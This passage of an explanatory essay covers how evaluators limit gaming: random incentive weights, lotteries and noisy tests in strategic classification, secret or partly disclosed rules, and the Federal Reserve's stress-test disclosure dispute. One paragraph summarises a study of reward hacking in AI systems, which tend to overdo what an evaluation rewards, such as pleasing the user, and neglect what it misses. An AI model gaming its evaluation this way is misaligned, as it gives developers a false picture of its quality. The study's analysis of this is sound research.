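If charities are not risk-averse enough, they will accept the gamble and neglect the harder subject anyway. In the example, this happens when *r* is below about 0.4. The foundation then compensates them for bearing a risk that brings the foundation no benefit.

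The coin is also useless if the foundation has little need for balance. When δ is no greater than λ, the extra value of the neglected subject isn't worth the extra effort of teaching it, so everyone is better off if each charity does what it finds easiest.

Each proof works by showing that, for any coin toss, there is a known contract that produces the same overall effort, exposes the charities to less risk and gives the foundation at least as much benefit.

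Ederer and colleagues also proved that the coin toss is better than every menu of known contracts in some extreme cases, provided that the evaluator cares enough about balance. One case is when agents only very weakly prefer one task to the other, because even a little risk is then enough to overcome that preference. Another is when agents are extremely risk-averse and the measurement errors are very small. A third is when the errors are negligible or nearly identical for both tasks, since spreading pay over two measures then does little to reduce risk. In each case, the coin toss does almost as well as if the evaluator knew everyone's preferences. For less extreme cases, the researchers used numerical examples and found the same tendencies.

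The NHS seems to meet several of these conditions. Hospitals know more than the government about which targets are easy for them, patients need both first appointments and follow-ups, and a manager who may be sacked over a bad rating has good reason to dislike risk. If the eye department had known that its rating might depend on either kind of appointment, it would have had less reason to cancel follow-ups. But random weights can only be applied to things that are measured. Bevan and Hood point out that the star ratings missed most of what makes clinical care good, and randomising the weights on the existing targets would not have changed that, just as it would not give Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher a reason to teach creative thinking.

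Commitment is less of a problem here than in random inspection, where an inspector who has deterred all cheating is tempted to stop visiting. The result is the same if the foundation chooses the odds while the charities are already teaching. If most charities neglected arithmetic, the foundation would want to make arithmetic more likely to count, and charities that expected this would teach more of it. In an earlier version of their paper, Ederer and colleagues also let the evaluator choose the formula after seeing the results. This worked at least as well as the coin, because neglecting a task makes the evaluator more likely to pick the formula that favours that task.

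### The restriction to simple formulas

These comparisons all assume that pay is *linear* once the coin has landed, meaning that each extra point in a subject adds the same amount. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction is crucial. Without it, a known formula could always replace the coin.

Suppose a charity's two results are 0.26 and 0.17. Under the coin toss it would get one amount or the other, and with *r* at 2 it would be equally happy with a guaranteed payment of about 0.21. The foundation could work out this guaranteed payment for every pair of results and publish the list. The charities would face the same incentives without the risk of the coin toss, so the foundation could pay them slightly less.

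Ederer and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that such a formula would be hard to describe and understand. They cite an experiment in which people who faced complicated incentives chose levels of effort further from the most profitable one. But complexity doesn't always harm the employer. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports field and laboratory experiments in which complexity led workers to put in more effort than was best for them, which improved efficiency.

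A known formula can also be simple. The foundation could pay according to the lower of the two results, which any charity's director would understand. If the tests were exact, both kinds of charity would then teach the two subjects equally, without a coin toss. The case for randomising is therefore strongest where the evaluator must use a simple sum of points or can't afford to measure everything.

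### Total effort in the laboratory

Gallo and Meyer tested random rewards in the laboratory and found that total effort fell. This alone doesn't contradict the theory. In the worked example, a charity does 0.5 units of work under the known contract and about 0.42 under the coin toss, because it spends part of its effort on a subject it finds harder. The foundation could raise β from 1 to 1.1 to restore the cost of the charity's effort to its former level, but it would have to pay more, and measurement errors would affect pay more. An evaluator who cares mainly about the amount of work, rather than how people divide it, would do better with a known contract.

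### AI systems under finite evaluation

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI systems, which developers often train by rewarding outputs that score well on an evaluation. Gaming such a score is usually called *reward hacking*. Wang and Huang assume that output quality has more dimensions than the evaluation covers, that the system has limited resources to divide among them, and that a share *s* of its behaviour follows the evaluation while the rest follows the developer's real aims. They prove that the system will tend to put too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation misses. They also define a distortion index, which for a dimension that the evaluation covers is *s* × (weight in the evaluation ÷ true importance) + (1 − *s*). If *s* is 0.5 and the evaluation gives twice the proper weight to pleasing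 the user, the index is 1.5 for pleasing the user and 0.5 for anything the evaluation ignores. Developers could in principle calculate the index before release to see what a system is likely to overdo. Wang and Huang argue that gaming gets worse without limit as systems gain more tools, because tools can interact, and 10 tools form 45 pairs while 20 form 190. Their proof shows that the share of dimensions covered approaches zero if spending on evaluation doesn't keep up, but not that the harm is unlimited. They leave experiments to future work, and they accept that the distortion is smaller when effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, as careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and clarity.

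## Random rules compared with secret rules

Ederer and colleagues use a coin flip to decide which results an employer pays for. An evaluator can also decide who passes at random, with a separate draw for each applicant, or it can use a secret rule. The two may look much the same to someone applying for the first time. But applicants who compare results can gradually work out a secret rule, whereas they still can't predict the next draw.

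### A lottery instead of a pass mark

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example of how a lottery can help. Half of the applicants are qualified and have a high score, and the other half are unqualified and have a low one. Faking a high score takes an unqualified applicant effort equal to half the value of passing. If the evaluator passes only high scores, every unqualified applicant fakes one, so the evaluator judges only 50 per cent of applicants correctly, and no other fixed rule does better. If it also passes half of the low scores, chosen at random, faking raises an applicant's chance of passing from 50 to 100 per cent. That gain only offsets the effort, so nobody fakes, and the evaluator judges 75 per cent of applicants correctly.

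The foundation in the earlier example could do something similar. Its charities' true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, those above 0.5 deserve a grant, and adding 0.2 to a score costs as much as the grant is worth. The foundation could refuse every charity that scores below 0.4, fund every charity that scores above 0.6, and let the chance of a grant rise steadily from 0 to 100 per cent in between. Adding 0.1 to a score then raises the chance by at most 50 percentage points and costs half of what the grant is worth, so no charity gains by inflating its score. The foundation wrongly funds 2.5 per cent of all charities and wrongly refuses another 2.5 per cent.

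| Rule | Errors if every charity can game | Errors if half can game | Grants' worth of gaming per 100 charities, if all can game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar at 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| Bar at 0.7 | 0% | 10% | 10 |
| Lottery between 0.4 and 0.6 | 5% | 5% | 0 |

If every charity can game equally well, the lottery is less accurate than a bar at 0.7, and its advantage is that charities waste nothing on gaming. If only half can game, the lottery is also more accurate than any single bar, because no charity games under the lottery and so differences in gaming ability don't affect the result.

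Braverman and Garg define a rule's *efficiency* as its accuracy minus what deserving applicants spend on gaming. They prove that, for a single score and fairly general costs, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to game. The proof replaces spending on gaming with a risk of rejection. If a charity would pay 30 per cent of a grant to be sure of passing, the foundation could instead give it a 70 per cent chance for its honest score. When the charity deserves the grant, accuracy falls by as much as the charity saves, so efficiency is unchanged. When it doesn't, the lower chance of passing improves accuracy. This argument requires the foundation to consider a grant's worth of spending by a deserving charity at least as bad as one wrong decision, and many evaluators would not.

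The lottery also works only if the foundation commits to running it. Once every charity has submitted an honest score, the foundation would rather fund all those above 0.5 and skip the draw. Braverman and Garg proved that an evaluator will be tempted to abandon any lottery that is more accurate than the best fixed rule.

If there are several evaluators, they would also have to coordinate. A charity with a true quality of 0.45 has a 25 per cent chance of a grant from one foundation. If three foundations run the same lottery separately, its chance of at least one grant is 58 per cent. Adding 0.01 to its score costs 5 per cent of a grant and would raise that chance by about 8 percentage points, so a charity that needs only one grant would start gaming its score again.

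### Making the test noisier

An evaluator that can't commit to a lottery may get a similar effect from a less precise test. In Braverman and Garg's two-score example, suppose unqualified applicants get a high score half the time by luck. The evaluator passes every high score and again classifies 75 per cent of applicants correctly. An unqualified applicant could pay to make a high score certain, but the expense would cancel out the gain. The evaluator has no reason to break its rule, because it can't tell which high scorers were lucky. Braverman and Garg suggest that policy-makers could produce this effect by restricting the information evaluators see.

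Noise can also make decisions fairer between groups. Braverman and Garg consider two equally qualified groups, one of which finds the test harder to game. A single bar set to maximise overall accuracy suits the larger group better. For scores that follow a bell curve, Braverman and Garg proved that the smaller group then gets less accurate decisions, whichever group finds gaming harder, as long as the difference in difficulty is not too large. With enough noise in the test, nobody games it, and decisions are equally accurate for both groups.

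Noise also destroys information, so overall accuracy improves only in some cases. Braverman and Garg construct one in which the groups are the same size and gaming costs one of them ten times as much. If nobody gamed, the evaluator would do better than by refusing everyone. Their formulas imply that, with gaming, the best bar keeps 88 per cent of that advantage and the noisy test keeps 91 per cent. The gain is small even though they chose the example to show one, and they did not test any of these results on data.

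### Drawing between two different rules

A lottery around a pass mark works on a single score, whereas Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study evaluators that use many features and choose at random between whole rules. In the latest version of the paper, the evaluator publishes a set of rules with their probabilities and makes a fresh draw for each decision. The best such mixture can never be worse than the best single rule, because the evaluator can give one rule a probability of 100 per cent. A badly chosen mixture may be worse.

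Geary and Gouk say an even mixture of two rules can reduce gaming in three ways, which they call dilution, deterrence and settling. Suppose the foundation offers £10,000 grants and has two possible rules, one based on staff certificates and the other on attendance registers. If they knew which rule applied, all the charities in this table would get the grant, by faking if necessary.

| Effect of the mixture | Cost of faking certificates | Cost of faking attendance | What the charity does | Chance of a grant |
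|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | £3,000 | £7,000 | Fakes certificates only | 50% |
| Deterrence | £6,000 | £6,000 | Fakes nothing | 0% |
| Settling | Already qualifies | £6,000 | Fakes nothing | 50% |
| None | £4,000 | £4,000 | Fakes both | 100% |

Satisfying one more rule now adds only 50 percentage points to a charity's chance, which is worth £5,000. In the dilution row, the charity pays for only the cheap fake and risks being judged by the other rule. In the deterrence row, both fakes cost more than £5,000, so the charity buys neither. In the settling row, the charity already has an even chance and won't pay £6,000 to improve it. The mixture doesn't help against the last charity, because each fake costs it less than £5,000.

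Dilution also occurs when nobody can satisfy both rules at once. Geary and Gouk illustrate this with people placed along a line. The unqualified half are clustered in the middle, and the qualified half are in two clusters, one at each end. Each rule cuts the line at one point and passes everyone on one side. The best single cut lies between the middle cluster and one of the end clusters, and every unqualified person can get across it. It also fails many of the qualified people at the far end, so its error rate is 0.61. Under an even mixture of two cuts, one passing people at the left end and the other passing people at the right, each unqualified person has to choose a side and so passes half the time. Qualified people also pass half the time, so the error rate is 0.50.

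That example makes the mechanism clear, but refusing everyone would also give an error rate of 0.50, since half the people are qualified. In Geary and Gouk's other, more impressive example, the qualified people are in a ball surrounded by a ring of unqualified people. A mixture reduces the error rate there from 0.43 to 0.34, mainly by deterrence.

All three mechanisms affect deserving and undeserving people alike. If the charity in the deterrence row runs an excellent reading programme but has lost its records, the mixture denies it a grant it would otherwise have got by faking them. A mixture therefore improves accuracy only if most of the people it discourages are undeserving. Geary and Gouk proved that the harm to deserving people is limited by how many of them each rule would reject on their honest features, so the evaluator should look for rules that are accurate on honest data but that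 people would have to game in different ways.

### Tests on fraud, credit and housing data

Geary and Gouk tested mixtures on three datasets, where the task was to identify fraudulent card payments, borrowers in financial distress or expensive houses. Their rules were *decision trees*, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. For each dataset they built a pool of different trees, all close to the best possible on honest data. They then simulated gaming and compared the best single tree in the pool with the best of 2,000 randomly chosen pairs.

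The pairs improved accuracy by up to 0.13 on the fraud data, 0.08 on the credit data and 0.15 on the housing data, where 1 is perfect. These gains appeared only when gaming was moderately hard. Nobody games the rules when doing so is very hard, so the single tree works well. When gaming is very easy, people can satisfy both trees, and neither method beats guessing. At one difficulty level on the credit data, the chosen pair did slightly worse than the single tree.

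Geary and Gouk also tried every mixture of three or more trees from a smaller pool of 30. Extra trees brought modest further gains on the fraud data, but little gain on the other two datasets, where they sometimes reduced accuracy. An evaluator that wants the benefits of randomising may therefore need only two good rules, although the experiment covered only mixtures that give every tree the same probability.

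The gaps of 0.13, 0.08 and 0.15 are the largest among 50 levels of gaming cost, so they are best cases. The single tree also came from a pool of trees that suit honest data, and that pool probably left out trees with deliberately strict cut-offs. Stricter cut-offs are the usual defence against gaming, and the experiment doesn't show how a mixture compares with a single tree that uses them.

### How a secret rule can mislead the evaluator

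People will guess where a secret bar is, so secrecy doesn't reliably stop them from aiming at it, even though it seems simpler than a lottery. Suppose every charity can add 0.2 to its score, so the foundation raises its bar from 0.5 to 0.7 without announcing it. The charities guess that the bar is 0.65. Those between 0.45 and 0.65 inflate their scores to 0.65 and fail. Those between 0.65 and 0.7 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and also fail. The foundation would make no mistakes with a public bar of 0.7. With the secret bar, it refuses every deserving charity between 0.5 and 0.7, or 20 per cent of the total, because the guess was 0.05 too low. A guess that was 0.05 too high would cause errors for only 5 per cent.

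Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error from hiding a rule the *price of opacity*. They proved that everyone whose result changes because they had to guess the rule would have passed if it were public and now fails. Some of these people didn't deserve to pass, so hiding the rule also corrects some mistakes, but no more than the public rule would have made. If the number of people affected is more than twice the number the public rule would have misjudged, most of the changes are new errors and the price of opacity must be positive.

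Secrecy can also reduce mistakes. Suppose the foundation had left its bar at 0.5, so that with a public rule it would wrongly fund 20 per cent of charities. If charities guess that the secret bar is 0.45, the undeserving ones stop short of 0.5, and the foundation makes no mistakes. Secrecy can therefore help an evaluator whose rule makes no allowance for gaming, but one that has already raised its bar needs deserving people to know what score they must reach.

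Ghalme and colleagues measured how secrecy affected the error rate in simulations based on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American site where people lend to each other. The lender used Hardt and colleagues' method, which allows for gaming by people who know the rule. Borrowers had to infer the rule from a sample of earlier decisions. Secrecy added about 9 percentage points to the error rate when borrowers saw only a few decisions, and still added about 4 points when they saw 4,096.

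When borrowers had to guess the rule from a small sample of the lender's decisions, the lender refused about half of the deserving borrowers who would have passed had they known it. Borrowers with few connections on the site would have fewer decisions to learn from, so they would suffer most. In one simulated case, the lender had refused all but one of a woman's acquaintances, so she wrongly concluded that she had to change her details. The lender refused her too, though she would have got the loan with her true details. The loan records are real, but the borrowers' reactions are simulated, and real applicants might be more reluctant to act on a poor guess.

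Secrecy can also slow down an evaluator that learns from its mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of past rules, as students do when they aim for last year's admission scores. Each older rule counts γ (gamma) times as much as the one after it. Shao and colleagues proved that hiding the current rule can multiply the evaluator's worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9. The worst case is taken over all possible sequences of applicants, and typical losses could be much smaller.

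### Telling people part of the rule

An evaluator can also disclose part of a rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the evaluator can publish a list of possible rules, provided the list includes the one it uses. In the paper's main numerical example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, people with at least 1.9 are qualified, and people will raise their score by up to 1 in order to pass. The evaluator sets the passing score at 2. If it announces this, everyone with a score of 1 or more raises it to 2, and 45 per cent of people pass without being qualified.

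Suppose people think there is a 90 per cent chance that the bar is 1.8 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 2. Someone already at 1.8 can raise their chance of passing by only ten percentage points by climbing to 2, so the climb is worthwhile only for people who start at 1.9 or above. All the qualified people reach 2 and nobody else does, so the evaluator makes no mistakes.

In this example the evaluator could say nothing, because people already believe that the bar is either 1.8 or 2. A partial announcement helps when their guesses range more widely. Suppose they give a 50 per cent chance to a bar of 1, 45 per cent to 1.8 and 5 per cent to 2. Climbing to 2 is then worthwhile only for people who start at 1.95 or above, so qualified people between 1.9 and 1.95 fail. If the evaluator truthfully announces that the bar is not 1, the chances of 1.8 and 2 double to 90 and 10 per cent, and these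 people no longer fail.

The evaluator benefits here because people mistakenly give a 90 per cent chance to a bar that it never uses. They would discover their mistake as soon as someone with a score of 1.85 told others that she had failed. The evaluator also has to know what people believe. Cohen and colleagues proved that, even with this knowledge, choosing the best list is NP-hard when beliefs can take any form, though they found efficient methods for cases where people consider every rule equally likely.

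In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) drop the assumption that people assign probabilities. The evaluator again publishes a list of possible rules, which they call an *ambiguity set*, and people change their features only if doing so lets them pass under every rule on it. In one example, a company announces that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. A candidate who is good at only one of these must prepare for the other or risk failing, so the announcement screens out those for whom preparing is too much work.

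In a test on artificial data designed to demonstrate the effect, a single published rule that took gaming into account was 88.4 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to 94.5 per cent with a list of two possible rules and 99.2 per cent with a list of three, although the evaluator used only one rule from the list. The others were there to stop unqualified people from gaming the rule in use. Leaving people unsure which features would count helped much more than being vague only about the pass mark, because vagueness about the pass mark has the same effect as making gaming harder or easier.

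A longer list is not always better. An evaluator could stop all gaming by listing a rule and its exact opposite, since nobody can satisfy both. But deserving people who fall just short of the bar would then have no way to reach it. Hikri and Rosenfeld found that a moderate amount of ambiguity usually gave the best accuracy. In one set of simulations, the burden on deserving people of making sure they passed first fell as the list grew longer, then rose. They propose that a regulator limit how many rules an evaluator may list or how much the rules may differ.

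### When people compare results

All these forms of secrecy rely on a fixed rule that people could eventually work out. The Kenyan fraudster with 30 SIM cards worked one out alone, and groups can do it faster. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA campaign asked the public to donate their data so that it could reverse-engineer the secret credit-scoring formula of the agency SCHUFA.

Geary and Gouk simulated this kind of cooperation. They gave simulated applicants a list of six possible trees, or in some versions a shorter list chosen by Cohen and colleagues' method. The evaluator used either one fixed tree or a mixture. Applicants applied one after another and reported their results to everyone else, and each report had a 5 per cent chance of error. After each report, everyone updated their beliefs about which trees were in use.

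Before anyone had shared results, the secret tree did about as well as the published mixture or better, with a small advantage on the fraud data and a much larger one on the credit and housing data. Within about 100 shared results on the fraud data, however, its accuracy fell to what it would have been if the evaluator had published it, which was below the mixture's. The same eventually happened on the other two datasets, even though people there never became certain which tree the evaluator was using.

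The mixture kept its advantage because even people who learned which two trees the evaluator was drawing between still had to give each a 50 per cent chance at the next draw. Hiding the mixture also gave the evaluator a temporary benefit. Once people had worked out the mixture, the evaluator did about as well as if it had published it from the start.

Hikri and Rosenfeld's cautious applicants are harder to learn from, because they rarely try anything that would reveal which rule on the list is real. On the credit and housing data, people learned nothing from watching results alone. Geary and Gouk then gave each person a 5 per cent chance of submitting an application meant to tell the rules apart, regardless of the consequences for that person. This was enough to remove the secret tree's advantage on all three datasets. A company that coaches applicants could pay for such tests, since it would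 profit from what it learned.

A real secret would probably last longer than 100 results. People in the simulation started with a list of at most six trees that included the right ones, while real applicants might face thousands of possibilities. In Ghalme and colleagues' simulations, borrowers had no such list and still made serious mistakes after seeing thousands of examples.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a new secret helps or harms the evaluator, probably mainly because their evaluators expected different things. Ghalme and colleagues' lender used a rule designed for people who knew it, while Geary and Gouk's evaluator chose a tree that would work well given what people believed at the start. A secret rule may work better than a lottery if the evaluator can predict people's guesses and applicants act alone and only once. Those conditions might hold for a one-off grant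 to charities that never talk to each other, but they would not hold for a credit score.

### Objections to deciding by lot

The most obvious objection to a lottery is that it treats equal cases differently. Two charities with identical forms can get different answers, and one that deserves a grant may miss it because of the draw. Braverman and Garg note that a lottery may be illegal in some settings, and that some jurisdictions require college admissions to follow a fixed rule.

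Geary and Gouk accept that this raises a question of fairness, but they reply that a fixed rule is imperfect too. An evaluator that raises its bar to guard against gaming knowingly refuses some deserving people, often those least able to game. The foundation's figures support this. With a bar at 0.7 and half of the charities able to game, every charity that the foundation wrongly refuses is honest. The lottery wrongly refuses a quarter as many, and gives honest charities the same chances as the others. A charity that loses the draw may still be dissatisfied, but the foundation can tell it exactly what its chances were, whereas a charity that fails under a secret rule can't find out whether the rule was reasonable.

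Applicants also need to know that the evaluator runs the draw as promised, so Geary and Gouk suggest audits or draws that the public can verify. Brazil could televise its lotteries, but a bank that makes thousands of lending decisions a day would need an automatic system that outsiders could check.

An evaluator that decides all its cases together could hold one public draw after the deadline and apply the same rule to everyone. Each applicant would face the same odds as with separate draws, so the incentives would not change, and applicants with identical forms would get the same answer. The foundation does this when it rolls a die to decide which section of the form counts. But all of a year's decisions would then depend on a single draw, so their accuracy would vary more from year to year. A lender that decides on applications as they arrive can't use this method, because later applicants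 could work out the rule from the first few decisions.

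## The dispute over publishing bank stress-test models

Every year the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, tests whether the largest banks have enough capital to get through a severe recession. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and lenders lose anything. For years the Fed kept the test partly secret, though the banks could easily afford to study it. Banking groups sued in December 2024 to see the full models behind the test. In September 2026 the Fed adopted rules that open its models and scenarios to public comment. One governor, who expects banks to game the models and scenarios, voted against the rules.

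### How a test result becomes a capital requirement

The Fed designs a hypothetical recession and uses its own models to project each bank's losses, revenue and capital during it. *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks clear the Fed's annual 'stress test'* (Sweet, 2026) describes the latest scenario, in which unemployment reaches 10 per cent, house prices fall by 30 per cent and share prices fall by 58 per cent. All 32 banks passed, with projected loan losses of $708 billion and a fall in their overall capital ratio from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent.

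The capital ratio is capital divided by *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which riskier assets count for more. US government bonds count for nothing, most mortgages for half their value and most company loans for all of it. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) explains how the result affects what a bank must hold. Every large bank needs a ratio of at least 4.5 per cent, plus a *stress capital buffer*:

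buffer = projected fall in the ratio + one year's dividends, or 2.5 per cent if that is larger

If a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a projected fall of 3 percentage points in its capital ratio and dividends worth 0.5 points, its buffer is 3.5 per cent. With the 4.5 per cent minimum, it needs a ratio of 8 per cent, or $80 billion of capital. (The eight banks that matter most to the global system also face a surcharge.) If the bank cuts the projected fall to 2.5 points by moving into assets that do better in the Fed's models, it needs $5 billion less, which it can pay out to shareholders. This is gaming if the bank would be no safer in a real recession.

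The minimum buffer limits how much a bank can gain by looking safer. A bank with the same dividends and a projected fall of 1.6 points, the overall figure for 2026, already has the lowest possible buffer, so it would gain nothing.

### What secrecy prevents and what it discourages

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analysed whether a regulator should reveal the models it uses in stress tests. In their theory, banks game a model they can see, but if the model is secret, they may avoid investments that would benefit society for fear of failing the test.

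A small example shows both problems. A bank can hold government bonds, sound loans or unsound loans. Sound loans earn it 3 more than bonds, unsound loans earn it 5 more, and failing the test costs it 20. The regulator's model makes mistakes, so it fails a bank with sound loans 20 per cent of the time and a bank with unsound loans 60 per cent of the time. If the model is public, the bank can search for loans that pass, and it always finds some of each kind. Its expected gains, compared with holding bonds, are:

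| The bank holds | Public model | Secret model, strict test | Secret model, easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound loans | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Unsound loans | 5 | −7 | −3 |

When the model is public, the bank picks unsound loans whose risk the model underestimates. If the model is secret and the test is strict, the bank chooses bonds instead, and creditworthy borrowers don't get loans. Leitner and Williams show that the regulator can solve this second problem by making the test easier. In the last column, the easier test fails sound loans 10 per cent of the time and unsound loans 40 per cent of the time, and the bank picks the sound loans.

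That level of difficulty doesn't lead every bank to make sound loans. If failing costs a bank only 5, it expects to gain 3 from unsound loans and 2.5 from sound ones, so it makes the unsound ones. If failing costs it 40, it still holds bonds. In an early draft, Leitner and Williams (2018) found that secrecy is not the best policy when the regulator is unsure enough about the banks' characteristics, even if the regulator can choose the pass mark.

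The published version adds that some disclosure may be best if banks have a large appetite for risk, or if a shortage of capital does little harm. Suppose the bank in the example values unsound loans at 15 instead of 5. It will hold them even under the strict secret test, because 15 − 0.6 × 20 = 3, which is still positive. Publishing the model would steer it away from the loans that the model correctly rates as bad. If shortages do little harm, gaming does little harm either, and the regulator has less reason to scare banks away from sound loans. The case for secrecy is strongest where shortages are costly, the fear of failing deters banks, and the regulator knows the banks well enough to set the right difficulty.

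A regulator can also reveal part of its model. Leitner and Williams found that under some conditions the best policy is a *cutoff rule*, in which what banks learn depends on a single threshold. For instance, the Fed could tell banks whether its projected loss on a type of loan is above or below 10 per cent, without giving the number. In other cases, more complicated rules can do better.

This theory fits the American test only loosely. A disappointing result there usually means a somewhat larger buffer rather than failure, so banks are probably less tempted to game the test and less afraid to invest than in the example.

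### Why the Fed held the models back

The Fed had already tried partial disclosure. Until 2018 it gave only a broad description of its models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it released more information about certain equations and key variables, and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. The Federal Reserve (2019) said it wanted to help the public understand the test better while keeping its ability to test banks independently.

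*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for withholding the rest. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who was at the US Treasury when the government first used stress tests in 2009, expects banks to move into riskier assets wherever a published model shows smaller losses than their own estimates. He also expects more *window dressing*, in which a bank adjusts its balance sheet to look safer, and more temporary hedges that reduce test losses but that no bank could maintain in a real crisis.

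He also fears that banks will come to hold similar assets, a worry the Fed had raised before 2019. Suppose the models understate losses on office loans. A single bank that exploits this endangers mainly itself, but if twenty do, a slump in office prices hits them all at once, and each bank that sells its loans lowers the price for the others. The test would miss much of this danger because it does not model how trouble at one large bank spreads to the rest. Banks that have to guess at the models will guess differently, so they are less likely to crowd into the same assets.

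Barr's third concern is that banks will neglect their own risk management and copy the Fed's models, creating what he calls a "model monoculture". Every bank would then miss any risk that the Fed overlooks. Even a bank that sincerely trusts the published model, with no intent to cheat, would contribute to this harm.

### The banks' case

Banks objected that a capital requirement binds them like any other regulation, yet they had no say in the models and scenarios that produced it. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires American agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit included the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce. They claimed that the stress tests broke the Act, as ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, trades sue Federal Reserve over stress testing framework* (2025)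 explains. According to The Star's *Banking groups sue Fed over stress tests* (2024), they complained of "vacillating and unexplained requirements" and asked the court to declare the models and scenarios for the 2024, 2025 and 2026 tests unlawful.

Their practical complaint was that the test results were volatile and inaccurate. A bank whose buffer jumps from 3 to 4 per cent for reasons it can't see will struggle to plan its lending, and may hold spare capital in case this happens again. Greg Baer, head of the Bank Policy Institute, called the resulting charges "inaccurate, volatile and excessive" in Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted*, and said they reduced lending and growth.

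Outsiders could not easily check whether he was right about accuracy. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, argues that confidentiality prevents independent verification, so little is known about how accurate regulators' models are. The paper uses data from the 2008 crisis to show that inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources at considerable cost. This is the best argument for disclosure because it applies whatever the banks' motives, since a bad equation in a secret model may go uncorrected for years.

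But banks have a motive to report only the errors that overstate their losses. Suppose the model contains five errors that each overstate a bank's losses by $1 billion and five that each understate them by the same amount, so the errors cancel out. If the bank's comments lead the Fed to fix only the first five, the projected losses end up $5 billion too low, although every correction was valid. Barr calls this a "one-way ratchet". The Fed could counter it by looking for the other five errors itself, or by relying on academics and other commenters who have no stake in lower requirements.

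### From the lawsuit to the final rules

The Federal Reserve (2024) gave way before the banking groups sued, announcing on 23 December 2024 that it would seek comment on major changes to the test and citing an "evolving legal landscape". The groups sued the next day anyway. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

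In April 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. The next month, both sides asked the court to pause the case, ABA Banking Journal reported. In October the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its models, how it designs scenarios and the scenarios for 2026. One of the governors who supported these proposals argued that openness would give people confidence in the test's fairness and that public feedback would help the Fed improve its models (Federal Reserve, 2025).

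Barr dissented, partly because the Fed published the models in the same proposal that asked whether publishing them was a good idea. Once a regulator has released a model, it can restore secrecy only by building a materially different one, so there is a strong case for asking before publishing, whatever one thinks of disclosure.

He also objected that the Fed was changing the models in the banks' favour. The new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion across the banks. The Fed replied that a new model of banks' revenue would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relies on estimates from the banking industry, which would have an incentive to make them more optimistic.

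In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the banks' buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones from models that took comments into account. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, saying that the comment process was already making the test stagnate. The freeze probably did not lower requirements overall, because the 2026 test projected the smallest fall in capital since the buffer began in 2020. But it let a bank that had become riskier keep its old buffer.

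The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports a vote of six to one. The stated aims are transparency, public accountability and less volatile requirements (Federal Reserve, 2026). Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. It will start averaging results in 2028, so that the averages include only models that have been through public comment. It expects no material change in total requirements. It has also asked for comments on improving its model of non-interest income, so part of the revenue model that Barr distrusted is still unsettled.

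Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count the larger loss. This makes hedging against only one shock less useful. If a hedge cuts a bank's loss from $10 billion to $4 billion under the first shock but leaves a loss of $9 billion under the second, the Fed counts $9 billion. A bank that knows both shocks in time can still hedge against both, but it has to pay for more protection.

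CFi.CN (2026), another Chinese financial news site, reported on 5 December that the banking groups had decided to withdraw their lawsuit. The groups said the Fed now discloses its models' equations, variables and coefficients before the test. The court will therefore probably never decide whether the old secrecy was lawful.

Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, would go further than either side. According to Bao, he thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, this would reduce the weight on the score to zero. Banks would have little reason to game the test, but the Fed would need another way to make requirements reflect each bank's risks.

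### What averaging changes

Averaging answers the complaint about volatility without revealing anything. Suppose a bank's results in three successive years are *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. Its buffer rests first on the average of *x*₁ and *x*₂, then on the average of *x*₂ and *x*₃. The change between the two is

(*x*₂ + *x*₃)/2 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 = (*x*₃ − *x*₁)/2

If results vary at random around a steady level, *x*₃ and *x*₁ typically differ by as much as the results of two neighbouring years, so the buffer moves half as much as before. This agrees with the Fed's estimate that the reforms will cut yearly volatility by about 50 per cent.

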